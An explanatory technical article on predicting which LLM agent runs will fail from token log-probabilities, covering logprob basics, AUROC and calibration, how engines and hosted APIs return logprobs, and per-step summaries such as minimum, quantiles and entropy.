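# Predicting which LLM agent runs will fail from token log-probabilities

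## Token probabilities, agent runs and how predictions are scored

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece before it writes one. An LLM agent is a model that can use other programs, such as a search engine or a command line, to work through a task in several steps. Agents often fail, so researchers have looked for ways to predict failure while an agent is still working. One method needs little extra computation because it uses the probabilities the model has already computed for the text it writes. A low probability means either that no option was clearly the most likely or that the model wrote something other than the most likely option, and both may be signs that the attempt is going wrong.

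Predicting failure is useful because failed runs waste time, energy and money. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and energy agents use on a laptop, with models small enough to run there. Its coding agent attempted SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, and failed on 406 of them. A failed attempt took 544 seconds and 3,005 milliwatt-hours on average, against 275 seconds and 1,467 milliwatt-hours for a successful one. By those averages, about nine tenths of the energy went into patches that did not work. An agent run in the cloud costs roughly a dollar for one coding task of this kind. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is also motivated by the compute agents keep using on attempts that are already bound to fail.

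A model already computes token probabilities to generate text, so saving them takes almost no extra computation. The predictor that uses them can also be tiny. Pham and colleagues report that theirs uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours per prediction. The practical question is how well token probabilities predict a run's outcome, and how early.

Researchers used low probability as a warning sign of errors in single answers long before anyone tried it on agents. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to detect classifier errors, and *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tested a score that rates a sentence by its least likely token. Later work on hallucination (fluent text that is false or unsupported) also examined single answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024) used minimum and average token probabilities,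 and *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) introduced a detector that needs only about ten candidate probabilities per token.

### Tokens and logprobs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the preceding space attached. Other languages use more tokens per word. For example, a 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens.

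Given the text so far, the network produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and they all add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The table shows their numbers, with the logarithm of each probability included as an addition.

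| Next token | Score | Probability | Natural log of the probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.8 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.1 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.9 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.5 | 0.02 |

The software then chooses one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which produces repetitive text. The usual method is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy example, "that" would come up about one time in twelve. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a value below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, as the last column shows. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the next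 position.

A token log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it wrote. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. The logprob is about −0.02 for a probability of 0.98, −0.7 for 0.5, −3.0 for 0.05 and −4.6 for 0.01. Raising *e* to the power of the logprob gives the probability.

Each logprob depends on everything that precedes the token. *Log probabilities*, a guide from the model-hosting company Together AI, shows the opening of an answer about sightseeing in New York. The token "New" has a logprob of −0.396, or a probability of 0.67, since the answer could have begun in other ways. The token "York" has a logprob of −0.000002, because almost nothing else could have followed "New" there. Most tokens in fluent text are similarly easy to predict, which is one reason to look at the few that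 are not.

Logarithms have two advantages over plain probabilities. First, they add where probabilities multiply, so the logprob of a passage is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. This sum falls as the passage gets longer, whatever the quality of the text. For example, 500 highly likely tokens, at 0.98 each, have a joint probability of about 0.00004. Second, logarithms spread out the low end of the scale. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the logprob by 0.01, while a drop from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers it by 1.6.

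A statement can have a high logprob and still be false. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a small example in which a model judges whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer a question in full. For a question that the article covers only in part, the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.6%. Together AI advises against using logprobs for open-ended writing and for long outputs, where it considers the values deep in a response noisier and harder to act on. An agent's output is usually both open-ended and long, so only tests on real runs can show whether the method works for agents.

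### What an agent run consists of

In ReAct, a common design for agents, the model works in steps. In each step, the model writes some reasoning and an action, and the environment returns a result, which the model reads before the next step. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instructions to success or failure.

Jurafsky and Martin reprint a short run from the 2023 paper that introduced ReAct. The agent had to find out which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the Apple Remote was originally designed for. It needed three searches and a final step to give the answer.

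| Step | Written by the model (has logprobs that reflect its choices) | Returned by the search tool (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan to identify the program, then a search for "Apple Remote" | An article: the remote was designed to control a media program called Front Row |
| 2 | A note that the program is Front Row, then a search for "Front Row" | No page of that name, and a list of similar titles |
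| 3 | A decision to try one title from the list, "Front Row (software)" | An article on the discontinued program |
| 4 | The conclusion and the answer, "keyboard function keys" | Nothing, since the run is over |

Only the middle column is evidence about the model's choices. A program could also run the search results through the model and compute their probabilities, but those would measure how predictable an encyclopedia's wording is. Tool output still affects the model's probabilities indirectly, because it becomes part of the text on which every later token depends. After the failed search in step 2, several next queries were reasonable. If the model's probability was split among them, the tokens naming the chosen query would have low logprobs, even though the choice was right. Low logprobs can therefore mark a difficulty that the agent then overcomes.

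In an agent run, the model writes fewer tokens than it receives. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Pham and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent received about 6,000 tokens per run and wrote about 600. Their coding agent wrote about 7,400 tokens per run, each with its logprob.

Pham and colleagues describe an unfinished run as a sequence

$$H = [S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, \ldots, S_t, A_t]$$

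in which $S_1$ holds the instructions and the task, each later $S$ holds tool output, and each $A$ holds the tokens that the model wrote together with their logprobs. The predictor takes $H$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. Theirs estimates the chance of success, and subtracting it from 1 gives a risk of failure. To train or test a predictor one also needs the true outcome of each run. For coding tasks a set of software tests supplies it. For the web questions, Pham and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade the answers, so any mistake by the grader becomes a mistake in the data.

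### Ranking: AUROC

Suppose a predictor gives risk scores to five runs. Three runs fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two succeed, with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. A good predictor scores failures higher than successes, and the simplest check is to compare every failure with every success, which gives six pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than both successes, so those four pairs are in the right order. The failure at 0.4 scores higher than the success at 0.1 but not the one at 0.5, so only one of those two pairs is. In total, five of the six pairs are in the right order, a fraction of 0.83.

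That fraction is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, with ties counted as half. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", because the same number is the area under a plot of correct alarms against false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. A value of 1.0 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that failed runs tend to get lower risk scores than successful ones. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.7 gets three pairs in ten wrong.

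Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC. The coding agent above failed 81% of the time, so a predictor that labelled every run a failure would be 81% accurate but would not help in choosing which run to stop. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives both runs in every pair the same score. AUROC does depend on which runs are compared, however, so its value across many different tasks (pooled AUROC) can differ a good deal from its value between attempts at the same task (within-task AUROC).

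### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is calibrated, about 70% of the runs it gives a 70% chance of success will succeed. Dividing all five risk scores by ten leaves AUROC at 0.83, but the average predicted risk is then 5% for a group in which 60% of runs failed.

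Calibration alone is not enough either. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated by giving every case the average rate. In the example, this means giving all five runs a risk of 0.6, which is correct on average but does not separate the bad runs from the good ones.

Expected calibration error and the Brier score both measure how closely stated probabilities match outcomes, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. When the prediction is a risk of failure, failure counts as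 1 and success as 0.

| Risk scores | AUROC | Expected calibration error (one bin) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 for failures; 0.5, 0.1 for successes | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| The same scores divided by ten | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 for every run | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The constant predictor has the best calibration error in the table and the worst AUROC. The original predictor has the best Brier score because that score measures both calibration and separation. Another weakness of expected calibration error is that it depends on the choice of bins. Five runs are only enough data for about one bin, but giving each run its own bin would raise the original predictor's error from 0.10 to 0.34. Lin and colleagues note that on real data the choice of bins can change which method ranks first.

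A good ranking is enough to pick the riskiest tenth of runs for human review, but weighing the cost of continuing a run against its chance of success requires a roughly accurate probability.

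## Recording log-probabilities from an agent

Developers can record logprobs if they run their own inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and uses them to generate text. If they pay for a company's hosted model instead, they get only what the company returns, and in late 2026 the companies with the strongest closed models return very little.

### Which engines and services return logprobs

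llama.cpp is an engine for running models on ordinary computers, and Pham and colleagues used it for AgentStop. It returns logprobs when a request sets the option `n_probs` to 1 or more. The response then lists each token's logprob and those of the most likely alternatives. vLLM, an engine for servers, also returns logprobs, and Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used it to record three coding agents. Both engines run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Together AI hosts such models and returns a logprob for every output token, so a developer can get the numbers without owning the hardware.

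OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, don't offer logprobs, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists among the parameters that developers must omit. For the earlier GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* allows logprobs only with reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers) set to `none`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Even with reasoning off, logprobs may be missing for some of an agent's output. OpenAI's API reference offers them "with assistant messages" and doesn't mention tool calls there. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the list of logprobs came back empty when the model had to follow a fixed output format.

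Google Cloud's API reference still defines a field for returning logprobs, but newer Gemini models don't fill it. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why those two models returned no logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the omission is intended for all 3.X models, but the reply does not cover Gemini 4. Another thread on the forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer Interactions API has no field for requesting logprobs.

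Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the response field empty. It returns no error, so a developer who doesn't check the field could record hundreds of runs without saving any log-probabilities. The page refers developers to the native Claude API for several missing features, such as strict tool schemas, but not for logprobs.

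Reasoning tokens are even harder to get from closed models. OpenAI's API can return them in encrypted form, and Anthropic's native API can return a summary of Claude's thinking, but neither provides the probability of each reasoning token. With an open-weight model, the reasoning is ordinary output, and the engine computes a probability for every token. But some chat interfaces move the reasoning to a separate field, and Together AI's examples turn reasoning off. A developer can check for missing logprobs by comparing their number with the number of tokens generated.

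### Before or after the sampling settings

An engine can report two probabilities for the same token. The raw logprob comes from the model's original scores, while the processed logprob comes from the distribution the engine samples from after it applies the temperature and removes unlikely tokens.

The engine can remove unlikely tokens in several ways. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. The engine then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The table applies these settings to the four-token example from the previous section.

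| Next token | Raw logprob | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | −0.81 | −0.53 | −0.73 | −0.55 |
| the | −1.11 | −1.13 | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| your | −1.91 | −2.73 | −1.83 | cannot occur |
| that | −2.51 | −3.93 | cannot occur | cannot occur |

The same model gives "your" a logprob of −1.91, −2.73 or −1.83 in the same text. vLLM returns raw values by default, and its `--logprobs-mode` setting can switch to processed ones. This default came with version 1 of the engine, so older recordings may not be comparable. llama.cpp also returns raw values by default. Its `post_sampling_probs` option returns processed values as plain probabilities instead of logarithms.

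Raw logprobs are usually better, because processed ones lose information as the temperature falls. Near temperature 0, almost all the probability moves to the top token, so the processed logprob of nearly every generated token is close to 0.

Sampling settings affect raw values too, because they determine which tokens the agent can write. Under min-p sampling with fraction $m$, every token written satisfies

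$$\ln p \geq \ln m + \ln p_{\max}$$

where $p$ is its raw probability and $p_{\max}$ is that of the most likely token. This holds when the engine applies min-p before temperature, as llama.cpp does by default. llama.cpp's default fraction is 0.05. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, no token with a raw logprob below −3.1 can appear. If the top token has only 0.2, the floor is −4.6. Top-p sampling is stricter where the model is nearly certain. With llama.cpp's default of 0.95, a top token that has a probability of 0.95 or more is the only one the engine can choose.

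This floor matters for a method based on the smallest logprobs. Suppose the tokens below the cut hold only 0.1% of the probability at each position. Without truncation, a run of 7,400 tokens, the average for Pham and colleagues' coding agent, would include about seven of them. Truncation would remove them all, both the harmless alternative wordings and the real mistakes. A predictor trained on truncated runs would therefore get values outside its training range if someone turned truncation off.

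With greedy decoding, which Mammen and colleagues used, a low raw logprob can only mean that the model's probability was spread over several options.

### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Rounding the weights changes the scores slightly, and therefore the logprobs. If rounding changes one token's score by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, that token's logprob changes by about $(1-p)\delta$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the change is 0.002 for a token with probability 0.98 but 0.095 for one with probability 0.05. The lowest logprobs, on which the predictor depends, are therefore the most sensitive to rounding.

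How much quantisation changes the logprobs depends on the model and the format. Mammen and colleagues used three models, but the one with quantised weights was also the largest, so their results cannot separate the effect of quantisation from that of model size. A quantised model's logprobs are still correct for its own runs, since the agent chose its tokens from those probabilities. Training a predictor on runs from the full-precision model and using it on the quantised one without testing it again is risky.

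Saving logprobs during the run is also safer than recomputing them later. llama.cpp's scores can differ slightly between generating a text and reading the same text back. vLLM can compute logprobs for existing text, but it has to process the full prompt again, even if part of the prompt is cached.

### Tokens to leave out

Some tokens in an agent's output carry little information about its decisions. Special tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, belong to the chat format. Others belong to fixed labels that the agent repeats. For example, Mammen and colleagues' prompts for command-line and database tasks require every reply to contain "THOUGHT:" and "ACTION:", which a model that has learned the pattern writes with near certainty. These labels pull the mean logprob toward 0, most strongly in short steps.

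Forced tokens can cause the opposite problem. An engine that restricts output to a fixed format, such as a JSON schema, may force a bracket where the model gave a word higher probability. The raw logprob of that bracket can be the lowest in the step, even though the format required the bracket.

When predicting failure from logprobs, it makes sense to leave out a final message that contains only a command to submit. Mammen and colleagues leave these messages out of a classifier that they train on the model's internal activations. In their set-up, an agent ends a run by writing "submit", and a run can last at most ten turns. A run that reaches the limit may never contain a submission, so a predictor trained on these messages could learn to recognise how runs end instead of how well they are going. A prediction made at submission would also come too late to stop the run early.

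### Scoring a closed model's actions with an open one

Developers who use a closed model can ask it how confident it is, or run it several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested using the probabilities of a second, open-weight model as a measure of confidence in the agent's proposed action. This second model, the scorer, reads the same context and tool descriptions as the agent, along with the proposed action. The scorers were mostly Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, and needed no training.

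Zhao and colleagues extract four different scores, which they call readouts:

- **Verdict.** The scorer answers whether the action is correct. The score is its probability for "YES" divided by its total probability for "YES" and "NO".
- **Teacher forcing.** The scorer processes the agent's exact call as if it were writing the call itself. The score uses its logprobs for the argument values, such as an order number or a date.
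- **Request-PMI** (pointwise mutual information). This is the logprob of the values given the full context, minus their logprob with the user's request removed. If a default value has a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it, it scores only 0.2. An order number that goes from 0.0001 to 0.3 scores 8.0.
- **Tool-choice competition.** The scorer compares the function the agent chose with similar functions, four of them in the main test.

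Different readouts catch different errors. The table gives an example for each, with AUROC measured between correct and incorrect actions.

| Readout | Test set | AUROC of the readout | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | AppWorld (coding tasks in simulated apps) | 0.894 | 0.788 |
| Teacher forcing | NESTFUL (nested function calls) | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Request-PMI | xLAM (single function calls) | 0.760 | 0.710 |
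| Tool-choice competition | Calls at risk of using the wrong function | 0.681 | 0.624 |

The gap was wider on hard programming problems, where the verdict had an AUROC of 0.825 on 139 solutions by one agent, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues used a large open-weight scorer for this test, so a small one might not do as well. On five other datasets combined, the smaller scorer's verdict beat stated confidence by only 0.022.

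When Qwen3-32B judged actions, its probability for the verdict gave a higher AUROC than a confidence score from 0 to 100 that it wrote out. The difference was 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. The same model had the same information in both cases, so the probability carried something that the written score lost.

Resampling worked poorly on agents whose output rarely varied. For two such agents, 94% to 96% of repeated calls were identical, and agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, while the teacher-forcing and PMI scores reached 0.72 to 0.77. On agents with more varied output, resampling reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the scorer had no clear advantage. Developers often can't make a closed model's output more varied. Anthropic fixes the temperature at 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and Google has deprecated its temperature, top-p and top-k settings, according to a July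 entry in TechDevNotes (2026), a log of documentation changes.

With teacher forcing, as with any use of logprobs, a higher logprob can go with more errors when the fluent, ordinary-looking call is wrong and the right one needs an unusual value. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled examples to decide, for each kind of task, whether a high score is a good or a bad sign.

Scores for single actions can also be poor predictors of whether a whole run succeeds. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores from each run's steps and got an AUROC of 0.39 for the outcome. Taking the lowest score instead gave 0.47. Both are worse than guessing (0.5), while the length of the run alone gave 0.61. On NL2BASH, a set of command-line tasks, the combined scores reached 0.64.

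The method reportedly fails in only one setting, tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Most errors there are omissions, and a scorer cannot rate a call that the agent never made. The benchmark also has no labels for whether each call was correct. Some signal remained at the level of whole runs, with an AUROC of 0.679 on 149 runs.

In another experiment, the agent saw the score after each step and could change its approach. Its success rate on NL2BASH rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, while random numbers in place of the scores gave 44.0%. On AppWorld it rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers gave 72.7%, so the gain there did not depend on the scores' values. AppWorld's failures mostly produce error messages, which the agent can read. On NL2BASH, about half of the wrong steps in a set of reference runs gave no error.

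### What to store for each step

- Every token the model wrote, in order, with its raw logprob and, if space allows, the logprobs of about ten alternatives.
- A label for each token: reasoning, action, fixed format marker or special token. With labels, a developer can save everything and decide later what to leave out.
- The temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p settings, and any required output format.
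- The exact model, its quantisation format, and the engine and its version.
- The step number, the tool's result, and whether the model finished its message or ran into a length limit.

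## Reducing a step to a few numbers

A step can contain ten tokens or several thousand, but most predictors need the same number of inputs every time. One solution is to pad each list of token probabilities with zeros up to a fixed length. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on single answers. Padding often worked poorly, and a few summary numbers per answer worked better.

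### The candidate summaries

Suppose a step has $n$ tokens with logprobs $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$. The mean logprob is their sum divided by $n$:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t$$

Raising *e* to the power of $\bar{\ell}$ gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is its reciprocal, $e^{-\bar{\ell}}$, so 1 means certainty and higher values mean less likely text. Both contain the same information as $\bar{\ell}$, so a predictor needs only one of the three.

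Other summaries use the logprobs sorted from lowest to highest, $\ell_{(1)} \leq \ell_{(2)} \leq \ldots \leq \ell_{(n)}$. The minimum logprob is $\ell_{(1)}$, which some papers negate and call the maximum negative log-likelihood. The $k$ smallest logprobs are $\ell_{(1)}, \ldots, \ell_{(k)}$. The $\alpha$-quantile is the value with a fraction $\alpha$ of the logprobs below it, so the 0.5-quantile is the median and the 0-quantile is the minimum.

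The table compares two 60-token steps. Every token in the first has a probability of 0.98. The second has the same probabilities except for one token, which has a probability of 0.05.

| Summary | All 60 tokens at 0.98 | 59 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logprobs | −1.21 | −4.19 |
| Mean logprob | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Geometric-mean probability | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | 1.02 | 1.07 |
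| 0.1-quantile | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Minimum logprob | −0.02 | −3.00 |
| Three smallest logprobs | −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | −3.00, −0.02, −0.02 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread at one position, whichever token it then writes:

$$H_t = -\sum_{i} p_{t,i} \ln p_{t,i}$$

Here $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $t$. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy can distinguish cases that have the same logprob. If a model samples from 20 equally likely tokens, the sampled token has a probability of 0.05 and a logprob of −3.0, and the entropy is 3.0. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the model samples the less likely one, the logprob is also −3.0 but the entropy is only 0.2.

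Calculating exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but most recordings keep only the top few. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) treats all the missing tokens as one extra token, which usually makes the result slightly too low. The error is much larger when the distribution is flat. If 20 tokens are equally likely and only five are recorded, this method gives an entropy of 0.96 instead of 3.0. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1 gives 1.6.

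### Averages hide single tokens

The 60-token example shows the main argument for using the lowest values. One very unlikely token lowers the geometric mean only from 0.98 to 0.93, the same as for a step in which every token has a probability of 0.93. In a 600-token step, the same unlikely token would lower the geometric mean only to 0.975. The minimum is 0.05 in both steps.

In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give real examples of this dilution, using a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to score reasoning written by larger models. An eight-token passage, "But again, only some cases are covered", had a mean logprob of −2.15. A 67-token passage that began with the same two words had a mean of −0.41, although its first token was also very unlikely (−5.48, against −6.69 in the short passage). They attribute the difference to first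 tokens, which count for less in longer passages. But leaving out the first token only narrows the gap from about 1.7 to 1.2, so the other tokens in the long passage must also have been easier to predict on average.

Gupta and colleagues studied the same problem in model cascades, where a small model answers first and a rule decides whether to pass the question to a larger, more expensive one. Using two sizes of FLAN-T5, they compared rules based on the sum, average and several quantiles of the logprobs. They also trained a small neural network that combined the quantiles with the sum and the average. The table shows how much better each rule did than choosing at random which questions to pass on, measured by the area under a plot of answer quality against the share of questions passed on.

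| Task | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8-quantile | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Logical relation between two sentences (MNLI) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Questions in Swahili (TyDiQA) | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French-to-English translation (WMT) | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

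The minimum did worse than chance on two of these four tasks. On translation, it was good at finding repeated phrases and garbled characters, which tend to include very unlikely tokens. The trained rule was the most consistent, though not the best on every task. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) repeated the comparison with models that handled several tasks at once, and the 0.4-quantile was again competitive.

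This work supports giving a predictor several points from the distribution, but it doesn't show that the lowest ones are always the most useful. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by averaging the lowest 10% of token probabilities in each piece of reasoning, and used this to choose which reasoning to grade when comparing nine models. Using the mean logprob of all tokens instead gave almost the same ranking of the models (correlation 0.983). The choice of measure may matter more when separating a single model's failed runs from its successful ones.

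### The minimum partly measures length

The more tokens a step has, the more chances there are for a very unlikely one. If each token independently has a probability $q$ of falling below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ tokens does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose 1% of tokens have a probability below 0.1. A 50-token step then contains at least one of them 40% of the time, and a 500-token step 99% of the time. A predictor that flagged every step whose lowest token probability was below 0.1 would flag nearly all the long steps, even if the agent did equally well on short and long ones. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact figures would differ. In Gupta and colleagues' translations, for example, tokens became more likely as the text went on.

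Averaging doesn't remove the effect of length either. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B's translations, summaries and maths solutions. Longer outputs looked less certain by total probability but more certain by perplexity and mean entropy. Gupta and colleagues found a similar reversal when choosing which outputs to send to the larger model. Using the sum of the logprobs tended to send long outputs, while using the average tended to send short ones.

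Recording the $k$ smallest logprobs instead of only the minimum shows whether a step has one unlikely token or many. In the example above, a 500-token step has about five tokens below 0.1 on average, and its tenth-smallest probability falls below 0.1 only about 3% of the time. In a 2,000-token step this happens more than 99% of the time, so a fixed $k$ still has the length problem when steps are long enough. Averaging a fixed percentage of the tokens, as Pathak and colleagues do, avoids that problem but brings back some dilution. A single token at 0.05 lowers the average of the lowest 10% to 0.83 in a 60-token step, but only to 0.96 in a 600-token step.

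Adding the token count as a separate feature lets the predictor treat the same low value differently in short and long steps. AgentStop uses the count along with the ten smallest probabilities. The count may also be useful on its own, because a struggling agent may write more.

A more direct approach is to compare steps of equal length, either by grouping them or by fitting a line. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length $n$, then subtract the prediction:

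$$u' = u - (\alpha n + \beta)$$

The corrected score $u'$ shows whether a text is more or less certain than usual for its length. This worked for translation, where quality hardly depended on length. On maths problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, so removing the whole effect of length would also have removed information about which solutions were wrong. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, of quality against length, and added that trend back to the score.

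Counting unlikely tokens is another option. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a method that multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most relevant to a model's final answer. When they replaced each of those probabilities with the same constant, so that the score depended only on the number of tokens selected, calibration generally improved. They then built a new score by counting the tokens on which two models strongly disagreed. Across eight models and four sets of maths problems, its average calibration error was 13.0%, compared with 39.3% for the geometric-mean probability. These results suggest that a predictor may not need the exact value of every low probability, but they concern calibration and don't show that counts rank answers better.

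### What the unlikely tokens are

Most tokens in a model's reasoning are easy to predict. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. The low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word, a piece of code or a formula.

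Wang, Yu and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". They tested whether these tokens matter by changing the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above 0.672 and for the rest. Lowering it at the forking tokens reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the forking tokens gave far better results than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could make the output nonsensical. Varied choices at forking tokens therefore seem to help the model, so a low logprob at one of them is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

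But most high-entropy tokens are not important decisions. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens involved in planning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning. Many were just variations in phrasing or calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability between them without changing the meaning. The paper finds real decision points by replacing a token with an alternative, letting the model continue and checking whether the result changes. This takes too much compute to do during every agent run, but it could help show which kinds of token a predictor should ignore.

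Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these sources of entropy mathematically. They make a list of connectives and formatting tokens, and treat everything else as content. If the listed tokens have a total probability of $s$, then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether the next token will come from the list, $H^{S}$ about which listed token it would be, and $H^{C}$ about which content token it would be. For example, a model choosing between "Wait" and "12" may be unsure whether to reconsider but quite sure of the number. Connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the highest-entropy fifth of positions in models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, but 3% or less in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. The same threshold can therefore select different kinds of token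 in different models.

Low-probability tokens can also be facts. *SH2* (2024) found that the words to which a model gave the lowest probability in existing documents were more often nouns and other content words than words such as "and" or "the". In an agent run, a file name is usually easy to predict when the agent copies it from a tool's output, but its tokens may have low logprobs if the agent has to guess it. These low logprobs are useful warnings, but a correct name can also have them if it is rare.

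*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about what to mention next, how to phrase it and whether the information is right. Only the last matters for checking facts. For an agent, uncertainty about what to do next may also matter, because the next action can decide whether the run succeeds. But an agent may be uncertain because several actions are equally good, and Lin and colleagues point out that a high-entropy step can be safe and a low-entropy step can be wrong.

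### Reasoning and actions

An agent can phrase its reasoning freely, but its actions usually have to follow the syntax of a command or tool call. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) compares entropy in the two parts across 500 coding runs on SWE-rebench, a collection of real GitHub issues. Entropy was high in the reasoning and fell sharply when the action began. Failed runs had higher entropy than successful ones in the reasoning but lower entropy in the action, so averaging over the whole step partly cancels the two differences.

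The lowest logprobs in a step probably come mostly from the reasoning, where entropy is higher. A summary based on them could therefore miss a wrong action to which the model gave high probability. Summarising the reasoning and the action separately avoids this.

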